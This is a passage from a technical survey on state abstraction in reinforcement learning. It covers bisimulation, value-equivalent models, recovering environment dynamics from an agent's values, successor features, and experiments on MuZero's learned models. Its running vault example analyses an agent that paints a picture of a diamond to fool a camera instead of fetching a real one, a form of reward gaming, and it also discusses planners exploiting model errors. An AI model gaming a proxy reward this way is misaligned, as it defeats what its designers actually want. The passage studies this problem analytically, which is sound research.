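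With $d = 10$, colour and counter make the number of states 100 times the number of positions. The encoder that preserves optimal values reduces this factor to 10, and the two looser encoders reduce it to 1. But planning with only the horizontal coordinate gives a suboptimal policy in this world, because planning requires comparing the values of different states, and that encoder merges states whose values differ.

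Learning by trial and error requires an encoder to preserve more than planning does. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, converges to an optimal policy when the encoder preserves at least the optimal value of every action. If the encoder preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates may not converge while the agent's behaviour keeps changing, although the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal.

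*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticises bisimulation as "pessimistic" because it compares states under all actions, including bad ones. A looser version compares only the average reward and transitions under one policy, so two states count as equivalent if they differ only in the reward for an action the policy never takes. Under this version, the states an encoder may merge depend on the agent's policy and can change as the agent improves.

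### When a latent state can express a utility

Suppose a designer has a utility $U(s)$ that gives a number to each state of the environment, for example 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it is dirty. The agent can only compute a function $u(z)$ of its latent state. The designer therefore needs a $u$ with $U(s) = u(\phi(s))$ for every $s$. Such a function exists exactly when

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; U(s_1) = U(s_2)$$

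If $u$ exists, any two merged states must have equal utility, because $u$ receives the same input for both. Conversely, if merged states always have the same utility $U$, the designer can define $u(z)$ as the utility shared by all states with latent state $z$. This holds regardless of how the encoder was trained or how large the network that computes $u$ is.

In the three-by-three grid, a utility over states consists of nine numbers, which the designer can choose freely. After the encoder merges each column into one latent state, the designer can choose only three. The designer can still make the agent prefer the middle column but can't make it prefer the top row.

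A utility that breaks the condition can't be approximated closely either. If two merged states have utilities 1 and 0, any value of $u$ is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A function fitted to labelled examples by minimizing squared error would give both states their average utility in the training set. If 90 clean floors with utility 1 and 10 covered lenses with utility 0 share a latent state, that average is 0.9.

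To plan for a utility, the latent state must be able to express it, and the latent dynamics must predict how it will change. Suppose state A leads to a red room and state B to a blue one, and neither room ever gives a reward. An encoder might merge A and B but keep the rooms apart. The latent state can then express the utility "the agent is in the blue room", but the dynamics cannot predict which room follows A or B from their shared latent state.

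This problem doesn't arise if the encoder's groups form a bisimulation. The latent state then determines the probability of every group after any sequence of actions. A designer can replace the reward with any utility that is constant on each group, and an exact model will predict that utility correctly.

### The vault example

A camera watches a vault, and a screen shows its picture. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while the screen shows a diamond. There are three states:

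- E: the vault is empty.
- T: the vault contains a diamond.
- P: the vault contains no diamond, but a picture of one is in front of the camera.

The agent can wait, fetch a diamond or paint a picture. Fetching has a penalty of 0.2, painting has a penalty of 0.1, and waiting has none. In E, fetching leads to T, painting leads to P, and waiting leaves the vault empty. In T and P, the choice of action doesn't affect the next state, but the penalties still apply. Each step in T or P has a 0.1 probability of leading to E, because someone removes the diamond or the picture falls. The discount factor is 0.9.

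A second camera shows the agent whether the first is pointed at a diamond or a picture, but does not affect the reward. We assume an ideal model, whose predictions are all exact and whose dynamics produce the same latent states as the encoder.

| State | Reward for waiting | Reward for fetching | Reward for painting | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | E, T or P, depending on the action |
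| T | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | T with probability 0.9, E with 0.1 |
| P | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | P with probability 0.9, E with 0.1 |

Putting T and P in one group and E in another gives a bisimulation, because T and P have the same reward for every action and each leads to the group {T, P} with probability 0.9. An encoder may therefore merge T and P under the strictest requirement in the table, and so under all the others.

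Their values agree as well. If the agent waits forever, the value $w$ of either state satisfies

$$w = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,w + 0.1 \times 0), \qquad w = \frac{1}{0.19} \approx 5.26$$

Starting from an empty vault, the agent can fetch or paint once and then wait:

$$\text{fetching: } -0.2 + \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.54, \qquad \text{painting: } -0.1 + \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.64$$

Painting is better than fetching by 0.1, the difference in cost. An agent that acts again whenever the vault becomes empty does better still, but painting is still the better action. The value of E is then about 8.08 if the agent always paints and 7.91 if it always fetches.

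Suppose the designer wants diamonds, so that $U$ is 1 in T and 0 in P and E. If $U$ replaced the screen's reward and the costs stayed the same, fetching once would still be worth 4.54, while painting once would be worth −0.1. But if the encoder merges T and P, $U$ does not satisfy the condition, and no function of the latent state can express "diamond present".

No other choice of $u$ would rank fetching above painting. Both actions lead to the same latent state, so every later term in the two plans is equal, and painting scores 0.1 higher. If neither action carried a penalty, the plans would tie.

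A policy can treat T and P differently even though they are bisimilar. Suppose the agent waits in T, where its value is 5.26, but keeps painting in P, where each step earns 0.9 and the value is $0.9/0.19 \approx 4.74$. A model would have to keep T and P separate to give this policy its correct value in both states.

Gelada and colleagues exclude such policies from their analysis and call any policy that acts differently on bisimilar states "fundamentally uninteresting", because searching over these policies takes effort and never increases the reward. That is correct for an agent whose only goal is the reward. But a designer who wants diamonds might need the agent to remove the picture and fetch a diamond, which requires a policy that acts differently in P and T.

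### A picture that never falls

If the picture stays in place forever, waiting in P earns a reward of 1 at every step and is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. Waiting in T is still worth 5.26. The expected reward for the second step is now 1 in P and 0.9 in T, so a latent state that predicts reward sequences must distinguish P from T. Their optimal values also differ, at 10 for P and about 9.48 for T if the agent paints as soon as the diamond is gone.

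The utility "diamond present" now meets the condition, although the picture has become more attractive to an agent that maximises reward. From an empty vault, painting is worth $-0.1 + 9 = 8.9$. The latent state contains the distinction, so a designer could use it, but how the reward head treats it is a separate question.

But the model separates T from P because one lasts longer than the other. If we add a fourth state, in which a diamond is bolted to the floor and never leaves, and every action there has the same reward and effect as in P, then this state is bisimilar to P. An encoder may merge the bolted diamond with the permanent picture and keep only the ordinary diamond separate, so a utility function over the latent states again cannot express "diamond present".

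Exact bisimulation has a sharp boundary. If the picture falls with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1, T and P are no longer bisimilar, though they behave almost identically. Bisimulation metrics measure such near misses. Gelada and colleagues use a version in which the distance between two states satisfies

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Bigl[(1-\gamma)\,\lvert r(s_1,a) - r(s_2,a)\rvert + \gamma\, W_d\bigl(p(\cdot|s_1,a),\, p(\cdot|s_2,a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

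Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Bisimilar states are at distance 0. The optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between the states divided by $1 - \gamma$.

In the vault, the distance between T and P is about 0.47 if the picture never falls and 0.024 if it falls with probability 0.11. In the second case, waiting is worth 5.03 in P and 5.26 in T. A network with limited capacity could merge T and P with only a small error in reward and value, even though the designer's utility differs by 1 between them. A small error in predicted value therefore does not guarantee that the model preserves another utility, even approximately.

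### Training permits merging but does not compel it

DeepMDP, the model that Gelada and colleagues study, learns from two errors. One compares predicted and actual rewards, and the other is a form of self-prediction:

$$L_r(s,a) = \bigl\lvert r(s,a) - \hat r(\phi(s),a)\bigr\rvert, \qquad L_p(s,a) = W\bigl(\phi p(\cdot|s,a),\, \hat p(\cdot|\phi(s),a)\bigr)$$

The term $\phi p(\cdot|s,a)$ is the distribution of latent states obtained by letting the environment move and then running the encoder. Write $L_r^\infty$ and $L_p^\infty$ for the largest errors over all states and actions, and $q_\pi(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. For policies that depend only on the latent state, and whose predicted value changes at a rate of at most $K$ as the latent state changes, Gelada and colleagues prove that

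$$\lvert q_\pi(s_1,a) - q_\pi(s_2,a)\rvert \;\leq\; K\,\lVert\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2)\rVert + \frac{2\,\bigl(L_r^\infty + \gamma K L_p^\infty\bigr)}{1-\gamma}$$

If the reward and transition errors are both zero, merged states have equal values. If the reward error is at most 0.01, the transition error is zero and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of merged states differ by at most 0.2. A similar bound limits the bisimulation distance between states whose latent states are close, so an encoder for which both errors are zero merges only bisimilar states.

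The inequality does not limit how far apart the latent states of two states with equal values can be, even if the two states are bisimilar. The definition of bisimulation also allows bisimilar states to be kept separate, because putting each state in its own group always satisfies the definition.

In the vault, one encoder could use two latent states, one for E and one shared by T and P. Another could use three. Both allow exact predictions of every reward and value, so training on reward and value errors alone doesn't favor either encoder. "Diamond present" can be expressed only with three latent states. Which of the two encoders results from training depends on other things, such as the network's design, its starting parameters and any penalty on its size.

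Even if a trained encoder happens to separate T from P, the designer can't rely on it to keep doing so. Further training could merge them without increasing any prediction error, and a utility function fitted to the old latent states would stop working. The designer can't tell from the loss alone whether the distinction is present, so someone has to examine the trained network.

### The objective and the sensors

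The agent in the vault can observe the difference between T and P through its second camera, so an encoder that merges them discards information it received. More cameras would not change this, because they would not affect the rewards or the transitions between groups.

Even without the second camera, the agent's history would usually be enough to identify the state. If the agent's last action in the empty vault was painting, and the screen has shown a diamond ever since, the state is P. Training only on reward and value does not require the encoder to retain which action it was.

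A different training objective could require the encoder to distinguish T from P. Reconstructing the second camera's image would penalise an encoder that merged them, since a decoder can't produce two different images from one latent state. A slightly higher reward for a real diamond would also penalise merging them. Any bonus in T makes T and P no longer bisimilar, though a very small bonus would leave the distance between them very small. To make fetching better than painting, the bonus has to exceed $0.1 \times 0.19 / 0.9 \approx 0.021$ per step. Adding this bonus requires the designer to already have a device that recognises diamonds and to be able to connect it to the reward.

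### When the reward is always zero

In the extreme case, every action in every state of the environment gives a reward of 0. All the states then form a single group, however many there are and however complicated their transitions. This grouping is a bisimulation because the rewards are all equal and every action leads back to the group with probability 1.

If every reward in an environment is 0, an encoder that always returns the same latent state predicts reward and value perfectly, and both of DeepMDP's errors are zero. That latent state contains no information about the environment, so it can express only constant utilities, which give the agent no reason to prefer any outcome.

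In less extreme cases, DeepMDP's reward error works against the collapse that self-prediction alone allows, because a constant latent state can't predict different rewards for different states. Gelada and colleagues saw the two errors compete when they trained a DeepMDP on images from a synthetic environment. Training stayed in poor solutions for a long time before it found a good latent state.

Rewarding a single transition can require an encoder to distinguish several states. In Lehnert and Littman's chain of three states, one latent state is enough if no transition earns a reward. If the third state's transition to itself earns a reward of 1, the reward sequences from the three states begin 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1, so a reward-predictive encoder must map each state to a different latent state.

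## When predictions of reward and value determine the environment

In the vault example, the latent state only had to support predictions based on a single reward. An agent that learns many rewards has to predict the value of its actions under each one, and each set of values narrows the range of possible transition probabilities. With enough suitable rewards, only one set of transition probabilities fits all the values. Reward and value would then determine the environment's dynamics, which is a serious objection to the view that states trained on them are only about reward.

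### One equation for each reward

Suppose a hall has a button that sends the agent to room A, B or C, with unknown probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. The agent then stays in that room forever and receives the room's reward on entering and at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a room with a reward of 1 is therefore worth 10 in total.

Let the first reward be 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. Entering the rooms is then worth 0, 10 and 20. If the agent correctly values pressing the button at 10, then

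$$10\,p_B + 20\,p_C = 10, \qquad p_A + p_B + p_C = 1$$

As in the earlier example with three rooms, these equations hold whenever $p_A = p_C$, so they can't distinguish equal chances of A and C from a guaranteed B. A second reward, of 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, removes the ambiguity. If the agent correctly values the button at 4 under that reward, then $10\,p_B = 4$, so $p_B$ is 0.4 and the other two probabilities are 0.3.

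The same works in general. The Q-value of an action is the value of taking it and following the policy afterwards. For a reward $r_g$ that the agent receives on entering a state, it satisfies

$$q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[\,r_g(s') + \gamma\, v_g(s')\,\bigr]$$

An analyst who knows the Q-values, the policy and the reward can compute everything in the brackets, because $v_g(s')$ is the average of the Q-values in $s'$, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Only the transition probabilities are unknown, so each reward gives one linear equation for each state and action. With the bracketed numbers arranged in a matrix $M$ that has a row for each reward and a column for each next state, the equations are $M\,p(s,a) = q(s,a)$.

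With $n$ states, each state and action has $n$ unknown transition probabilities. Since they sum to 1, $n-1$ further independent equations determine them. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 in the three rooms would add nothing to rewards of 0, 1 and 2, because doubling the rewards only doubles the equation. Similar algebra gives the condition under which Grimm and colleagues' value-equivalent set shrinks to the true model.

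### How many rewards are enough

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* how many reward functions are enough to determine several kinds of environment. They call each reward function a goal and assume that the analyst has the policy, the reward functions and exact Q-values for every goal.

| Environment | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | 1, for almost all reward functions |
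| Finite, at most $N$ possible outcomes per action, which the analyst knows | $N-1$, for almost all reward functions |
| The same, but the analyst doesn't know which outcomes are possible | $2N-1$, for almost all reward functions |
| Finite, random, no limit on outcomes | As many as there are states, for almost all reward functions |
| Continuous, with a reward for coming close to a target | Targets covering the whole state space and a margin around it |

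For continuous environments with random outcomes, they prove the last result only if the agent follows the same policy for every goal.

"Almost all" means that rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution work with probability 1. Rewards that people design are often exceptions, because they give many states the same number. Letcher and colleagues mention a maze with a reward only at the goal, where the optimal value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. If two squares are equally far from the goal, we can't tell from a move's Q-value which of them the move leads to. Adding a small random number to each state's reward breaks these ties. But in the vault, this would mean giving T and P different rewards, which again requires a device that can tell a diamond from a picture.

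Near-ties are a problem too if the Q-values contain errors. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference between two columns of $M$. For a deterministic environment with $m$ actions, the proof shows that the analyst recovers every transition exactly if the error in the Q-values is less than

$$\frac{\Delta}{2(1+\gamma m)}$$

The theorem as printed multiplies by $1+\gamma m$ instead of dividing, which contradicts its own statement that recovery can fail once the error reaches $\Delta/2$. If the agent follows one policy for all goals, the limit is $\Delta/(2(1+\gamma))$, which doesn't depend on $m$.

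Suppose the vault's designer adds a bonus of about 0.021 per step in T, the smallest that makes fetching as good as painting. In E, fetching always leads to one state and painting always leads to another, so the analyst only has to work out which action leads to which state. The discounted values of T and P now differ by 0.1. The Q-values are about 5, and the analyst needs them to be accurate to within 0.026 to tell T and P apart reliably.

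In random environments, a single reward may not be enough to determine the transition probabilities, even if the analyst knows the Q-values of all policies at all discount factors. For example, the button's Q-value under the first reward is $(p_B + 2p_C)/(1-\gamma)$. Changing the discount factor only rescales this number, and changing the policy has no effect because the agent can't leave the rooms. Letcher and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that the same problem can arise for any single reward.

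### Extracting a model in practice

To extract a model from a trained agent, Letcher and colleagues use a method they call P-learning. Q-learning adjusts the values to fit the environment. P-learning keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the Bellman equation holds as nearly as possible. When the model is a table of probabilities, they prove that the method ends at the analyst's initial guess $p_0$ plus a correction:

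$$p_0(s,a) + M^{+}\bigl[\,q(s,a) - M\,p_0(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket measures how far the guess is from matching the agent's values, and $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which solves the equations as closely as possible. If the columns of $M$ are independent, the correction cancels the guess completely. Otherwise, the guess determines whatever the values don't. In the button example with only the first reward, an analyst who starts from three equal probabilities gets them back, and one who starts from "always B" gets "always B" back. Both models fit the agent's values, and they differ only because the analysts started from different guesses.

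The experiments gave better results than the theorems guarantee. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each rewarding the agent for bringing the fingertip close to a given point, whereas the theorem for continuous environments requires infinitely many goals. The extracted model predicted joint angles and velocities with a normalised squared error of 0.00012, even though the agent's Q-values had an error of 0.57. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three new goals, one of which was to reach a certain angular velocity.

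Although none of the training rewards depended on velocity, the value of a position goal depends on it, because the fingertip's future position depends on how fast the joints are moving now. A reward defined on a few variables can therefore constrain a model of other variables, as the reward at the end of the three-state chain constrained the model of the earlier states.

In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on position goals and another on velocity goals. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as evidence that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. Since the two models also share most of their error, some of the similarity may come from using the same extraction method for both.

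Better agents also yielded better models. Across Reacher networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between the agent's return and the model's error was −0.98. In three versions of the Four Rooms maze, one goal was enough for near-perfect recovery when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be teleported. All of these environments are small. Letcher and colleagues did not study partially observed environments or test P-learning on very large ones.

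### Agents that can achieve many goals

An analyst can also recover dynamics without Q-values. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use only the agent's choices. Their agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The environment is finite and fully observed, and every state can be reached from every other.

A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$, with

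$$\lvert \hat p - p \rvert \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 at $n = 51$ and at most 0.01 at $n = 5{,}001$. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs about twice the depth for the same guarantee. For a rare transition with $p = 0.01$, the bound at $n = 51$ is about 0.02, twice the probability, so a competent agent can ignore some rare events.

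The analyst extracts the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability 0.3. The agent has to return to $s$ and take $a$ ten times, and it can succeed either by reaching $s'$ at most $r$ times or by reaching it more than $r$ times. The goal requires the agent to commit to one of these options, and its actions show which it chose. At $r = 2$, the best choice is "more than 2", which succeeds with probability 0.62. At $r = 3$, it is "at most 3", which succeeds with probability 0.65. From where the agent switches, the analyst can infer that the unknown probability is near 0.3. More trials give a more precise estimate.

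This method does not work on a myopic agent, meaning one that is competent only at goals it must achieve with its next step. Suppose one switch turns on a lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. The agent only has to know that the first switch is better, and it would choose the same switch if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal myopic agent's policy implies no useful bound on any transition probability. Goals with several steps are different because the agent has to compare the probabilities of whole sequences.

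The theorem requires competence at many goals. Letcher and colleagues put the number at the product of the goal depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states, which is 100,000 for goals of depth 50 in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Richens and colleagues tested an environment of this size with agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to the settings in its title and proves that the result also holds for less general agents.

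### Successor features and unseen rewards

An agent can also learn its dynamics and its reward separately, so that one can change without the other. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, do this for rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features. Let $x_k$ be the vector of features at step $k$ and $w$ a vector of weights, so that the reward is $w^\top x_k$. The successor features of an action are the expected discounted sum of the features that follow it:

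$$\psi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,x_0 + \gamma x_1 + \gamma^2 x_2 + \cdots\,\bigr], \qquad q_w(s,a) = w^\top \psi_\pi(s,a)$$

The dynamics affect only $\psi_\pi$ and the reward affects only $w$. If the reward changes, the agent can compute its new Q-values without learning anything more about the environment.

In the vault example, let the first feature be 1 when the screen shows a diamond and the second be 1 when the vault contains one. If the agent acts once in E and then waits, the successor features are (4.74, 4.74) for fetching and (4.74, 0) for painting. With the weights (1, 0), which give the original reward, painting is better because it has a smaller penalty. With the weights (0, 1), which instead reward having a diamond in the vault, fetching is better. But if "diamond in vault" is not among the features, no choice of weights can add it to the reward.

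Successor features also depend on the policy. They give the correct value of fetching and then waiting, but the best policy for the new reward may involve something other than waiting. An agent trained on one fixed reward doesn't have to learn successor features, because it needs only their weighted sum, and many different vectors $\psi$ give the same sum.

Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, tested how well several kinds of model choose actions for rewards that they were not trained on. Each reward was defined by a set of weights, called a reward direction, on the physical observations of a simulated body. Their model, CQM, predicts only how the future features differ between actions. They compared it with a world model that predicts the next observation, successor features, and a value predictor that receives the reward's weights as an input. They trained the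 value predictor on 32 reward directions and tested all the models on 16 others.

To make the task harder, Chen and colleagues added 64 randomly changing numbers that the agent can't influence and mixed them into every coordinate of the observation. The table shows how often each model picked the best first action.

| Simulated body | Physical observations | Chance | CQM | Value predictor | Successor features | World model |
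|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 33% | 100% | 99% | 42% | 25% |
| Reacher | 6 | 20% | 96% | 85% | 35% | 26% |
| Cheetah | 17 | 20% | 64% | 61% | 37% | 27% |
| Walker | 24 | 20% | 31% | 27% | 27% | 30% |

The value predictor's results matter most here, because it learned only from values and still did well on new rewards for three of the four bodies. This is possible because values are linear in the reward's weights, so the values for enough independent directions determine the values for every other direction. Thirty-two directions are enough for all four bodies, so the poor result on Walker shows that a network may fail to learn what its training data determine.

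Chen and colleagues caution that their test measures only the choice of the first action, after which the agent acts at random for the rest of a 12-step rollout. They do not take the results as evidence that a model can solve the standard tasks for these bodies, such as making Walker walk. They also do not claim that CQM, as they trained it, preserves rewards that are not linear in the observations. The value predictor is a stand-in for value-equivalent methods in general, so its results do not show how MuZero would perform.

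### An agent with one fixed reward

MuZero normally learns one game with one reward, so most of these results do not apply to it directly. Go is deterministic once both players' moves are given, so almost any single reward function would be enough to determine the environment. But the reward in Go is the result of the game. If both players follow fixed deterministic policies, every position has a value of 1, 0 or −1, and the value of a move shows only which of three large groups the next position belongs to. MuZero's play is partly random, so its values vary more, but positions with equal or nearly equal values are still common.

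MuZero's policy and reward targets add constraints beyond a single Q-value, but they would not distinguish T from P in the vault, because the two are bisimilar.

Adding rewards helps only if the new ones distinguish states that the existing ones don't. A designer could train the vault agent on a hundred rewards, all computed from the screen. As long as the agent acts the same way in T and P, the two columns of $M$ are equal in all hundred rows, and the equations determine only the sum of the two probabilities. One reward that depends on the second camera would do more to distinguish T from P than all hundred. If an agent's rewards depend on many different facts about its environment, its predictions determine much more about that environment, and it is hard to maintain that its values are only about reward.

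The theorems also assume that the analyst has already chosen the list of states, and the equations give only the probabilities of moving between them. An analyst who lists E, T and P can ask whether the agent's values determine those probabilities. An analyst who lists only "screen shows a diamond" and "screen shows none" can recover a correct two-state model without noticing that anything is missing.

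### Recoverable dynamics and dynamics in use

An analyst may be able to compute transition probabilities from an agent's values even if the agent never computes them. Similarly, a table of driving times between towns contains enough information to reconstruct a rough map, but a driver can look up a driving time without using a map or even having one.

Richens and colleagues draw this distinction. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Their algorithm recovers the environment's true dynamics, which need not match any model the agent has. If they instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, but they have then assumed that the model exists rather than proved it.

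The Reacher experiment leaves the same gap. The policy that reached the target velocity was newly trained inside the extracted model, while the original agent had learned only to choose actions for its position goals. The experiment shows that the agent's values contained enough information for someone else to plan with, provided they also had the reward functions and a list of the state variables.

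MuZero is the reverse case. Its search runs on learned latent dynamics, so it certainly uses a model, but that model need not match the environment's dynamics. Even if an analyst could recover every transition in Go from MuZero's values, the latent states in its search might still not follow those transitions. To find out what they follow, researchers have to examine the network itself. The usual approach, as Richens and colleagues describe it, is to find the internal activity that appears to represent some fact, change that activity, and check whether the agent then acts as if the fact had changed.

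## What has been found inside trained MuZero models

The results so far apply to models whose errors are zero or within known limits, but a trained network isn't guaranteed to meet either condition. Researchers have studied trained MuZero agents by comparing the model's predictions with what the environment does and by trying to recover the environment from the latent states.

### How far the predictions hold

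He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable. From a given state, they took a sequence of $h$ actions and compared the rewards it earns in the environment with the rewards the model predicts:

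$$\Bigl|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\;\Bigr|$$

They call this the value prediction error, although the value head plays no part in it.

The first test used MuZero's own policy in the states that this policy visits. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in *Breakout*. Training had unrolled the models for the same number of steps, so the growth does not come from predicting further ahead than they had been trained to. He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their training data. The growth of the error is more informative than this conclusion, because value equivalence is an exact relation that hardly any trained network could satisfy.

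The second test scored every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments, and this pattern seemed to become more pronounced with training.

Many of those sequences are ones no sensible agent would try, so the third test used better policies. He et al. saved copies of each agent during training and used the model from one point in training to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

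A model that evaluates better policies inaccurately gives a planner little help in finding them. The same problem arises when a designer wants to give the agent a new goal, because the best policy for that goal will often take actions that the old policy avoided, for which the model is least accurate.

### Search without the policy network

MuZero's policy network guides the search towards the actions it rates as likely. He et al. removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. They also replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in *Breakout*. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*.

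With the policy network's guidance restored, planning in the learned model did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from planning in the simulator. In *Breakout*, planning never beat the policy network.

Free search is a severe test because its 128 steps of random play take the model far beyond the ten steps it was trained on. MuZero normally uses the value head instead of random play, so the failure doesn't show that its ordinary search is useless.

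An earlier experiment also pointed to a fault in the value head. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) tested trained MuZero agents with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy network. Performance collapsed, even when the true simulator replaced the learned model. The simulator makes no errors about dynamics, so the likely cause was the value head, which seems to have been unreliable for actions the agent seldom takes. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, five steps of this search are enough to try each of the five actions once. An agent that then took the action with the highest value did much worse than one that followed the policy network without searching.

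The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole and found that searches guided by the policy network had smaller value errors than searches without it. If a designer has a new goal, the old policy network steers the search towards actions that earned the old reward, but removing it exposes the search to the model's errors.

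MuZero often needs little search after training. Hamrick and colleagues tested it on eight tasks and found that agents that searched only during training reached a median of 90.3 per cent of full MuZero's score. The main exceptions were Acrobot, which involves swinging a double pendulum upright, where the score fell from 620 to 203, and Go on a 9 × 9 board, where the win rate against a strong amateur program fell from 72 to 40 per cent. High scores on the other tasks are therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate, as the earlier Atari results with a single search pass also suggested.

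### What optimisation does with a model's errors

A planner chooses whatever scores best in the model, and this favours plans that the model overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a formal account of the problem. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy in the environment and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

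$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. In the vault, fetching once and then waiting is worth 4.54, and painting once and then waiting is worth 4.64. A model that gives the picture a 0.11 chance of falling, when the true chance is 0.1, values painting at only 4.42 and so ranks it below fetching.

The paper's main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the set of policies considered includes at least one policy along with all small variations in its action probabilities. Under these conditions, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same return.

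The proof is based on how $J$ and $\hat J$ change when a policy changes slightly. If some small change raises one and lowers the other, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If no such change exists, $J$ and $\hat J$ always rise and fall together, and the proof shows that they then rank all policies in the same order. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem.

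The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will be costly. A second result limits the cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action. Then the model and the environment cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each if

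$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\leq\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The same small model error becomes much more dangerous when the agent plans further ahead. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the effective horizon is 10 steps, the highest possible return is 10, and the bound rules out reversals larger than about 0.83. If $\gamma$ rises to 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound allows reversals of almost 50.

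By a known theorem, a model that is proper value equivalent for every policy is not exploitable, but He and colleagues found that MuZero's models lack this equivalence. The theorem concerns two sets of transition probabilities over the same finite list of states. MuZero's latent states are not such a list, so the theorem applies to MuZero only by analogy.

### The shape of the latent space

A model can predict reward correctly from many different kinds of latent state, so its predictions alone don't reveal which kind it has learned. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) were the first to examine MuZero's latent states closely, in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. They trained agents on MountainCar, whose state is just the car's position and velocity, and limited the latent state to four numbers so that they could plot it. They then ran a grid of positions and velocities through the encoder.

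The grid appeared as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others, but still recognisable. These agents had no decoder and no loss term for position or velocity. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero recovers the state space "to a large extent".

This is direct evidence that training on reward, value and policy can produce latent states with information about the environment. But MountainCar is an easy case, because how soon the car can reach the goal depends on both its position and velocity. An agent that predicts value well therefore has to retain both in its latent state. The experiment included no irrelevant information that the encoder could have discarded.

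The encoder also rearranged the states. States with high and low values often lie side by side in a plot of position against velocity, but they were far apart in the latent space. De Vries and colleagues interpret this as grouping states by how quickly the car can move between them, and say that MuZero has retrieved essential parts of the dynamics. However, MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states that are close in this sense also have similar values, as they acknowledge. It is therefore unclear from the plot whether dynamics or value explains the grouping.

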